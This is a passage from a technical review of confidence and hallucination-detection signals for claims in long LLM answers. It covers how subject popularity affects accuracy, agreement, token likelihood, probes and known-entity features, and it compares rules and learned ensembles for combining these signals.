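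A loss of 0.10 would remove most of the benefit of using a probe. The linear probe in the main comparison scored 0.85 on LongFact with this model, so a probe trained only on trivia would score roughly 0.75. Perplexity scores about the same and needs no labels.

Probes transferred better from long answers to short ones than from short to long. When judging TriviaQA answers, probes trained only on long answers scored within 0.05 of probes trained on TriviaQA. Training on a mixture of long and short answers gave the best results overall, and Obeso and colleagues used that mixture for their main probes.

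They attribute the asymmetry to differences in the training data. One plausible difference is that a trivia question has a single answer to judge, so a probe can do well by recognising questions the model tends to get wrong. A long answer can contain both true and false details in response to the same question, so a probe trained on such text has to learn what distinguishes them.

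## Effects of how well known the subject is

Language models are trained on far more text about some subjects than others. The amount of text about a subject strongly affects both a model's accuracy and the confidence signals, though it doesn't affect all the signals in the same way.

### Measuring popularity

The most direct measure of how well known a subject is would be how often it appears in the model's training text. Min and colleagues grouped the people in FActScore by their frequency in training text. Many developers don't publish their training text, so researchers often use substitutes, such as monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page or the number of links to it from other pages. *SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls people with more than 100,000 page views a month "head" entities, those with fewer than 10,000 "tail" entities, and those in between "torso" entities.

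Page views reflect current interest, so a news story can make a person look well known even if the training text hardly mentions them. *Pantheon 1.0, a manually verified dataset of globally famous biographies* (2015) instead counts the Wikipedia language editions that have an article on the person. Its second measure, the Historical Popularity Index, also uses page views outside English and the time since the person's birth. The index is lower for people whose views come mostly from a few languages or a short burst of attention.

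Researchers can also test what the model itself recalls about a subject. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked models for several facts about each entity. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. With this method, lucky guesses can make an unknown entity look known.

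### How accuracy falls with rarity

In the FActScore tests of 2023, the share of ChatGPT's claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least-known. PerplexityAI's share also fell by half, even though it had access to a search engine. Earlier studies of short questions had found that retrieval made accuracy much less dependent on the subject's popularity.

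Rarity also varies between facts about the same person. Min and colleagues found that claims later in a biography were less accurate for all three systems. They suggest this is because the facts a biography gives first, such as nationality and profession, appear more often in training text, and because early errors lead to later ones.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues provide a newer but less direct measurement for Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025. They compared each claim with 20 new answers and computed the share that contradicted it, leaving out answers that didn't mention it. In their training-set biographies, this share averaged 0.16 for head entities and 0.48 for tail entities. It isn't an error rate, because a model can repeat the same mistake in every answer, but it suggests that rarity still matters a great deal.

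Part of the measured fall in accuracy may come from errors in the truth labels. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) checked the same biography claims against web search and against the subject's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported, though the web check was sometimes too lenient and accepted bare song titles as supported claims. The comparison doesn't separate famous people from obscure ones, but obscure people tend to have shorter articles, so true claims about them are probably more likely to be labeled "not supported".

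### Agreement among repeated answers

When a model has learned little about a person, it often has to guess, and its guesses tend to vary between answers. If it picks a birth year at random from 20 equally likely candidates, a given year recurs in only one new answer in 20 on average. The few facts it has learned recur much more often, so agreement between answers should separate true from false claims well. Agreement works less well when a guess has an obvious default. A model that has learned nothing about a painter except her Norwegian name might write every time that she was born in Oslo.

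When the subject is famous, the model has learned more facts than fit into one answer, so a true but minor detail may recur across answers as rarely as a made-up one. The model may also repeat a common misconception in every answer. The table shows two invented biographies with 20 claims each, checked against ten new answers.

| Kind of claim | New answers that repeat it | Claims about obscure person | Claims about famous person |
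|---|---|---|---|
| True and central | 10 of 10 | 5 | 8 |
| True but minor | 1 of 10 | 0 | 10 |
| False, varies between answers | 1 of 10 | 14 | 1 |
| False, repeated every time | 10 of 10 | 1 | 1 |

Agreement has an AUROC of 0.97 for the obscure person and 0.47 for the famous one, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Pooling all 40 claims gives 0.72, which is far from the value for either biography.

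Ignoring omissions when measuring agreement would avoid penalizing minor details. This made agreement perform much worse on the biographies in *Atomic Calibration*, but those covered people of mixed popularity, so it might still help when all the subjects are famous.

Repeated errors are common enough to matter. For a study by Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, annotators checked 2,000 of Qwen3-14B's claims against outside sources and judged 18.6% of them false. The published rates imply that about 39% of these false claims had a contradiction rate below one half. Treating a claim's absence from other answers as evidence against it might catch some of these errors, but not those that recur in every answer. The claims came from several kinds of question, and the results are not split by popularity, so they don't show whether repeated errors are more common for famous subjects.

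### Token likelihood

Token likelihood should also work well when a model is guessing about an obscure person, because the model spreads its probability over many names or dates. For a famous person, token likelihood may be too low for true details because the model could mention many other details instead. Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP) should reduce this problem, but it can't detect a widespread misconception to which the model assigns a high probability.

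The available evidence comes from short answers. Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows* (2026), tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA. Their signal uses only the first token of the answer that carries content. It takes the 100 most likely candidates for that token, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and computes

$$\varphi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100},$$

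where $H$ is the entropy of the rescaled probabilities. The score is 1 if one candidate has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. Semantic agreement is the share of ten sampled answers that mean the same as the original. The table gives the average AUROC over the three models.

| Signal | PopQA | TriviaQA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
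| Semantic agreement | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence had a significantly higher AUROC than semantic agreement in only three of the six combinations of model and question set. Gabriel and Wang therefore say it matches semantic agreement, with about one eleventh as much generation.

PopQA includes many obscure subjects, and the models answered 24% of its questions correctly, compared with 59% on TriviaQA. First-token confidence and agreement both scored about 0.1 higher on PopQA, while verbalized confidence hardly changed. One possible explanation is that guesses about obscure subjects vary and the model's stated confidence reflects this poorly. But the two sets also differ in the style of their questions and answers, so popularity may not be the cause.

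The result may not carry over to long answers, as Gabriel and Wang acknowledge. A short question determines what the first token of the answer must be about. In a biography, the first token of a claim also depends on which fact the model mentions next.

### Self-assessment

A model that judges a claim may respond mainly to the name in it, giving high confidence to any plausible claim about a famous painter and low confidence to every claim about an obscure one. It would then do well only on pooled AUROC, like the first signal in the earlier example of two biographies. Kim and Kang found that stated confidence barely separated right from wrong answers to the same question, which is some evidence of this problem, although they tested short answers.

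One could ask a model about the right birth year and a wrong one for both a well-known painter and an obscure one. If the model's confidence changes much more between the painters than between the years, it depends mostly on the name.

Pooling claims about well-known and obscure subjects can also hide poor calibration in any confidence signal. Suppose every claim has a confidence of 0.7. Half the claims are about famous people, and 90% of those are true. The other half are about obscure people, and 50% of those are true. Overall, 70% of the claims are true, so the scores are perfectly calibrated for the whole set, but they are 0.2 too low for famous people and 0.2 too high for obscure ones.

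Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, found that calibration methods that worked well across all biographies failed within some groups of people. They defined the groups by demographic attributes such as sex, but they mention that error rates may also differ between local politicians and national leaders. One of their remedies repeatedly finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest size-weighted calibration error and shifts those scores. Using group information improved calibration both within groups and overall. Such a correction could make scores for obscure people more realistic, but shifting all of one person's scores equally would not change which claims about that person look most doubtful.

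### Known-entity features and probes

Ferrando and colleagues found features inside language models that distinguish known from unknown entities. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They read the hidden state at the last token of each basketball player, film, city or song name. For each feature, they subtracted the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did, or the reverse. They then chose the features that best separated the two groups across all four types.

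In Gemma 2 2B, one such feature was active on "LeBron James", and another was active on the made-up player "Wilson Brown" and the misspelled name "Michael Joordan". The best features were in the middle layers. Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

These features also affect what a model writes. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown instead of refusing. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

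A probe trained on claims could learn to rely on features that track how well known a name is, because false claims are more common about obscure subjects. It would then give low scores to everything in a biography of Wilson Brown, including the true claims, and high scores to errors about LeBron James. These features could still help detect a made-up co-author in an answer about a famous person, but not a real and equally famous person wrongly named as co-author.

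Ferrando and colleagues did not test whether claim probes depend on these features. They also found features that seem to represent uncertainty and that predict wrong answers, so a probe could use those as well as name recognition.

### AUROC by popularity on long answers

Very little direct evidence exists on how popularity affects the signals in long answers. *Atomic Calibration* uses biographies of people who vary widely in popularity but reports one AUROC for all of them. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues split their results by popularity, but only for their own probe, SpanUQ, which has about 25 million parameters and learns to predict the contradiction rate from the hidden states of a single answer. The table gives its results on biographies written by Qwen3-14B.

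| Popularity | Biographies | Claims | Average contradiction rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 52 | 1,386 | 0.29 | 0.953 |
| Torso | 84 | 2,150 | 0.32 | 0.951 |
| Tail | 64 | 1,416 | 0.31 | 0.937 |

The probe did almost as well on obscure people as on famous ones, but its AUROC measures how well it predicts which claims the new answers mostly contradict, not which claims are false. A misconception that recurs in every answer counts as reliable, so the test can't detect the failure one would most expect with famous subjects. The test also leaves out any claim that no new answer mentions, which removes many invented claims and minor details. The researchers balanced the test set by uncertainty, which is why the contradiction rates are so similar across the three groups. The rates would differ much more in ordinary biographies.

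The probe doesn't seem to rely only on the subject's name. Across all question types, it ranked the uncertain claim above the reliable one in 94% of pairs from the same answer, with claims again judged by contradiction rate. In a biography of the actor John Derek, it assigned high uncertainty to the invented birth name, birth date and parents, but low uncertainty to correct facts about his career.

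The same study shows how misleading pooled results can be. SelfCheckGPT, an agreement method, gave each answer a single score, which the researchers assigned to every claim in it. Its within-answer AUROC therefore had to be 0.5, but its pooled AUROC was 0.81 for Qwen3-14B. The scores and the labels both came from comparing repeated answers, which probably raised the pooled AUROC.

### A decisive test

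To separate the effect of popularity from a signal's ability to find errors, a study would have to compare signals on subjects of similar popularity, and only between claims in the same answer. With an open model whose training text is published, researchers could group subjects by how often they appear in that text. They could then compute each signal's AUROC within each answer and average the results for each group. Answers about famous subjects contain few false claims, so that group would need many more answers.

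The study should also report pooled results, because the signal that performs best within every group can still do worse than another when the groups are combined. Suppose a signal scores a true and a false claim about an obscure person 0.9 and 0.5, and a true and a false claim about a famous person 0.4 and 0.3. It ranks both pairs correctly, but its pooled AUROC is only 0.75, because the true claim about the famous person scores below the false one about the obscure person. A signal that ranks the true claim higher 80% of the time, both within and across groups, would do worse in each group but better on the pooled measure.

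Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, found such reversals in real data. They compared 35 uncertainty methods on 11,019 answers by Stable LM 2 12B to four sets of questions. In 66 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method did better than the other on each of the four sets but worse on some mixture of them. All 66 reversals disappeared after the researchers adjusted each method's scores to have a similar distribution on every set. The study grouped answers by question set, but the same could happen when answers are grouped by how well known their subjects are.

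The results would be easier to interpret with a baseline that scores every claim by the subject's page views alone. Its pooled AUROC would show how much a signal can gain just from reflecting how well known the subject is. It would also help to report errors that recur in most new answers separately from those that vary. If the reasoning above is right, agreement should do best on obscure subjects and lose much of its lead on famous ones, where new answers often omit true details and more of the errors recur.

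## Whether combining signals helps

No signal ranks claims best on every model and subject, so a developer may want to combine several. This improves the ranking only if each signal helps separate true claims from false ones and they err on different claims. Suppose a biography of a famous painter mentions a true but minor prize. New answers from the model rarely repeat it, so agreement across answers is low, but the model may still rate the claim highly when asked. Averaging the two scores then ranks the claim higher than agreement alone would. Averaging doesn't help with a common misconception, which the model will probably both repeat and rate highly.

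A simple model shows how large the gain can be. Suppose the scores of true claims and the scores of false claims follow bell curves of the same width. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative normal distribution, let $a$ and $b$ be the values for which $\Phi(a)$ and $\Phi(b)$ equal the AUROCs of the two signals, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the signals among claims with the same truth value. After rescaling the signals to the same spread, their plain average has

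$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}}\right).$$

The table applies this to a signal with an AUROC of 0.80 and two possible partners.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Partner at 0.80, plain average | Partner at 0.65, plain average | Partner at 0.65, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Adding an equally good second signal helps even at a correlation of 0.5, but an unweighted average with a weak signal can easily be worse than the better signal alone. The weak signal's best weight is zero once the correlation $\rho$ reaches $b/a$, which is 0.46 in this case.

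### Which signals make different mistakes

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* found that confidence signals of the same type (agreement or self-assessment) correlated more strongly with each other than signals of different types did. Combining two self-assessment signals, such as ratings and P(True), did not improve calibration.

Part of this pattern follows from how the study computed the signals. Its two agreement scores use the same 20 new answers, and its two versions of P(True) differ only in whether the prompt includes context. The correlations are also hard to interpret because they cover true and false claims together. If half the claims are true, two signals with an AUROC of 0.80 and independent errors still have a correlation of about 0.26 under the model above, because both tend to be higher for true claims.

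The signals correlated more strongly with each other for whole answers than for single claims. Averaging over an answer cancels much of the noise in individual scores and leaves what the signals have in common, such as lower confidence about obscure subjects. Combining signals may therefore help more in ranking claims than in ranking whole answers.

### Rules for combining two scores

The simplest rule is a weighted average of scores $A$ and $B$, $C = \alpha A + (1-\alpha)B$. It treats a claim with scores of 0.9 and 0.3 the same as one with two scores of 0.6 if the weights are equal. *Atomic Calibration* proposes two rules that lower the score when the signals disagree. AdjustedAlpha changes the weight to $\alpha' = \alpha + \gamma(B-A)$, where $\gamma$ is a small constant. Substituting this into the average gives

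$$C' = \alpha' A + (1-\alpha')B = C - \gamma(B-A)^2.$$

The rule therefore equals the weighted average minus a penalty for disagreement. DampedFusion multiplies the average by a factor that shrinks as the gap grows, $C' = C\,(1 - k|B-A|)$. The table uses equal weights, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $k = 0.02$, the example values in the paper.

| Rule | Scores 0.9 and 0.3 | Scores 0.6 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
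| Weighted average | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Minimum | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.450 | 0.600 |
| Product | 0.270 | 0.360 |
| AdjustedAlpha | 0.564 | 0.600 |
| DampedFusion | 0.593 | 0.600 |

The penalty in AdjustedAlpha is the same whichever signal is higher. But a model's ratings are often high for nearly every claim, so large gaps occur mainly where agreement is low. The penalty then mostly counts low agreement a second time.

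### Gains from adding self-assessment to agreement

*Atomic Calibration* combined agreement with ratings from 0 to 10 for Llama 3 8B. For Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, it combined agreement with P(True) with context. The table gives AUROC.

| Model and test set | Agreement | Partner | Product | Weighted average | AdjustedAlpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, biographies | 0.831 | 0.711 | 0.841 | 0.844 | 0.852 |
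| Llama, LongFact | 0.773 | 0.669 | 0.796 | 0.799 | 0.804 |
| Llama, WildHallucinations | 0.820 | 0.798 | 0.870 | 0.870 | 0.883 |
| Mistral, biographies | 0.819 | 0.775 | 0.823 | 0.847 | 0.850 |
| Mistral, LongFact | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.818 |
| Mistral, WildHallucinations | 0.813 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.844 | 0.840 |
| Qwen2, biographies | 0.838 | 0.755 | 0.831 | 0.848 | 0.846 |
| Qwen2, LongFact | 0.819 | 0.779 | 0.817 | 0.828 | 0.826 |
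| Qwen2, WildHallucinations | 0.825 | 0.812 | 0.839 | 0.843 | 0.841 |

A weighted average of the signals achieves most of the gain from combining them. It beats agreement alone in all nine rows, by 0.023 on average, and AdjustedAlpha raises the average gain only to 0.025. The paper's conclusion that its two new rules are consistently best is true for Llama, but for the other two models, AdjustedAlpha beats the weighted average in only one of six rows.

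The gain is largest for Llama on WildHallucinations, where the two signals are almost equally good. AdjustedAlpha beats agreement by 0.063 there, but it beats the best single signal, P(True) with context (0.835), by 0.048.

The weighted average and the two new rules have parameters that the researchers tuned on separate validation data. The product needs no labels and still beats agreement in seven of the nine rows, but its average gain is only 0.014. It does slightly worse than agreement for Qwen2 on biographies and LongFact.

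AdjustedAlpha is more useful for calibration. On biographies and WildHallucinations, it had a lower expected calibration error than the weighted average for all three models. On Llama's biographies, the error fell from 0.109 to 0.041. Its penalty can only lower scores, so it helps when confidence is too high, as it was on biographies. On LongFact, where most claims are true, the penalty made calibration very slightly worse.

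Combining signals can also help by breaking ties. Jiang and colleagues added the model's stated confidence to agreement, the share of sampled answers that support a claim. With five sampled answers, this raised AUROC for all six pairings of model and test set, by 0.020 on average. With ten answers, which produce fewer ties, the average gain was 0.008, and the combined score was worse than agreement alone for GPT-4 on both test sets.

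The losses for GPT-4 may come from weighting the two signals equally. With ten answers, each one changes the agreement score by 0.1, so a difference of 0.15 in stated confidence affects the combined score more than one answer does, even though stated confidence was the much weaker signal. Ranking claims by agreement and using stated confidence only to break ties would avoid this.

Closeness centrality, a graph signal that uses the same sampled answers but not stated confidence, beat the combination in all 12 tests. Extracting more information from one source can therefore work better than adding a second. Han and colleagues nevertheless found that the combination matched their probe.

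### Joining token likelihood with agreement

Token likelihood and agreement both depend on a model's output probabilities, so their errors may overlap. Gabriel and Wang tested this on short questions by combining first-token confidence with semantic agreement in a logistic regression.

| Model and question set | Correlation | First-token AUROC | Agreement AUROC | Gain over first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
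| Llama, PopQA | 0.76 | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.017 |
| Mistral, PopQA | 0.59 | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.009 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.75 | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.012 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.019 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.54 | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.045 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.67 | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.024 |

The average gain is 0.021. A low correlation between the signals isn't enough for a large gain, as the two Mistral rows show. Adding agreement helped most on TriviaQA, where the two signals were equally good, and least on PopQA, where agreement was much weaker. The signals could overlap less in long answers, where token likelihood also reflects the choice of which fact to mention next.

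Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, combine the two families without training. They multiply an uncertainty score from the token probabilities of the answer by its average dissimilarity to $M$ sampled answers:

$$u_{\text{CoCoA}} = u_{\text{info}} \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(1 - g(y_*, y_i)\big).$$

Here $y_*$ is the answer the user sees, $y_i$ is a sampled answer, and $g$ is their similarity from 0 to 1. Semantic entropy can also use both kinds of information by adding up the probabilities of sampled answers with the same meaning. Vashurin and colleagues argue that this often fails because a model can give very different probabilities to two wordings of the same answer. The only probability CoCoA uses is that of $y_*$.

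Multiplying perplexity by dissimilarity improved the prediction rejection ratio in eight of nine combinations of model and task. The tests covered question answering, translation and summarization with the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B. On question answering, the ratio rose by 0.020 to 0.039.

Multiplication also worked better than addition, probably because the two quantities have very different scales. The negative log-probability of a long answer can be 20 or more, while dissimilarity never exceeds 1, so likelihood would dominate a sum. A product avoids this problem because rescaling either factor leaves the ranking unchanged. But a dissimilarity of zero makes the product zero, however low the token probabilities are, so an error repeated identically in every sample would look certain.

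*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests a more cautious rule for high-risk uses: take the larger of the two uncertainties, so that an answer is flagged if either is high. This rule also depends on how the two are scaled, because a negative log-probability exceeds 1 whenever the probability is below 0.37. Without rescaling, the rule would often just return the likelihood score.

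None of these experiments scored claims in long answers. Testing CoCoA on claims would be straightforward, with Claim-Conditioned Probability as the likelihood score and the share of new answers that don't entail the claim as the dissimilarity.

### Learned ensembles on claims

A developer with labelled claims can train a classifier to find the best combination of signals. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) ran the most direct test of this on long answers in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* They asked four Gemini and GPT models for facts about 500 rivers and 84 edible mushrooms. Each answer contained about 32 claims, which Gemini-2.5-Flash checked against Wikipedia.

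The ensembles combined eight signals for each claim: verbalized confidence, P(True), and six measures of the claim's position in the graph of claims and sampled answers. One of the six, degree centrality, is essentially plain entailment. The researchers trained four kinds of classifier on 70% of the data, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 25 random splits. The table gives AUROC for the best single signal and for logistic regression.

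| Model | Mushrooms: single | Mushrooms: ensemble | Rivers: single | Rivers: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Combining signals with logistic regression helped in all eight cases, by 0.01 to 0.03. Choosing the best of the four classifiers in each case raises the gain to between 0.01 and 0.04. Chauhan and colleagues call their comparison conservative because they used the test data to pick the best single signal, but they picked the best ensemble that way too. The results for logistic regression alone don't depend on choosing the best ensemble.

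Degree centrality was the best single signal or tied for best in every case. P(True) was often weak, with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.60 for the Gemini models, so the ensembles had little to gain from self-assessment. Without a test that leaves out one family of signals at a time, we can't tell how much of the gain came from self-assessment and how much from the additional graph measures.

Some of the gain may also come from distinguishing between answers rather than between claims within an answer. PageRank values are smaller when the sampled answers contain many different claims, as they probably do when the model is guessing. A classifier could use this to give lower scores to every claim about an obscure river, which would raise pooled AUROC but not within-answer AUROC. This might explain why, for GPT-4o on rivers, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) reached 0.71 and a weighted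 average only 0.68, but the study does not report within-answer results.

The ensembles were much better calibrated than the single signals. For the Gemini models and GPT-4o, degree centrality had an expected calibration error of 0.13 to 0.20, compared with 0.03 to 0.07 for logistic regression. Combining signals is probably not the reason, since the weighted average also combines them but cannot rescale or shift the scores, and its error was 0.11 to 0.27. Fitting a logistic regression to agreement alone might calibrate it just as well.

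Chauhan and colleagues also trained ensembles on restricted groups of signals, using five sets of short questions. Ensembles that used only the token probabilities of a single answer beat the best individual signal of that kind in only 11 of 20 cases, which supports the view that similar signals add little to one another. Ensembles of signals that need only text, most of them agreement measures, beat the best of those signals in 19 of 20 cases, so different ways of measuring agreement can still complement each other.

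On the same short questions, learning how to combine signals can improve on the best single signal, but it doesn't always. With Gemini-2.5-Pro on the mathematics set BigMath, the best ensemble reached 0.88, compared with 0.82 for CoCoA, the best single score. With GPT-4o-mini on SimpleQA, the ensemble did no better than the best single signal.

### Adding other signals to a probe

A probe on hidden states could also take agreement or self-assessment as inputs. It might make different errors than agreement does, since a probe can assign low confidence to an error that the model repeats in every answer. Chauhan and colleagues could not test this combination because the providers of their models don't release activations. Han and colleagues had both kinds of signal for the same claims but compared them without combining them.

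Existing evidence gives little reason to expect a large gain from combining signals. Li, Ma and Wang found that hidden states added almost nothing to a strong output-based detector on open-ended questions, and Shelmanov and colleagues' detector overfitted when given hidden states as input. A safer design would train a small probe first, then combine its single score with agreement, so that the final classifier learns only two or three weights.

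### New domains and costs

Weights that work on one subject may be wrong for another because the strengths of the signals change, but moderate errors in the weights do little harm when both signals are useful. With Llama 3 8B, for example, agreement clearly beat P(True) on biographies but not on WildHallucinations. Under the bell-curve model with a correlation of 0.25, the best weight for agreement is about 65% on biographies and 47% on WildHallucinations. Using the biography weights on WildHallucinations would lower AUROC only from 0.884 to 0.876, still well above either signal alone.

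Results from Chauhan and colleagues agree with this so far. Ensembles trained on rivers worked as well on mushrooms as those trained on mushrooms. When ensembles trained on mushrooms were used on rivers, AUROC fell by up to 0.03, which could remove most of the gain on rivers, although no ensemble did worse than the best single signal. But this is a mild test, because both sets used the same prompt and checker. Chauhan and colleagues did not try the ensembles on a very different domain or another model, and they warn that the losses there could be much larger. Graph measures whose values depend on the number of claims are especially risky if answers in the new domain are longer.

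Combining signals can also require labelling hundreds or thousands of claims. Chauhan and colleagues report gains from as few as 100 labelled examples, but in long-form tests each example is a whole answer. The simpler ensembles levelled off at 10% to 20% of the data, which is 50 to 100 answers for rivers, or roughly 1,600 to 3,200 labelled claims, and about 270 to 540 claims for mushrooms.

An ensemble needs no more labels than finding the best single signal does, so Chauhan and colleagues argue that it adds almost no overhead. But it does take more computation, because the developer has to compute all of its signals for every new answer. With ten samples and 32 claims, their ensemble takes 31 generations for the graph and 64 short queries for self-assessment, while plain entailment with five samples takes six generations.

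Whether combining signals justifies the extra computation depends on which signal a developer already uses. In Gabriel and Wang's tests, adding agreement to first-token confidence required about 11 times as much generation, for an average gain of 0.021. Adding self-assessment to agreement takes much less extra computation. In *Atomic Calibration*, it increased the running time of agreement with 20 new answers by about 40%, and a weighted average of agreement and P(True) gained 0.009 to 0.031 for Mistral and Qwen2. Because sampling more than five answers adds little, a developer who already has five would probably gain more from one P(True) query per claim than from five more answers.
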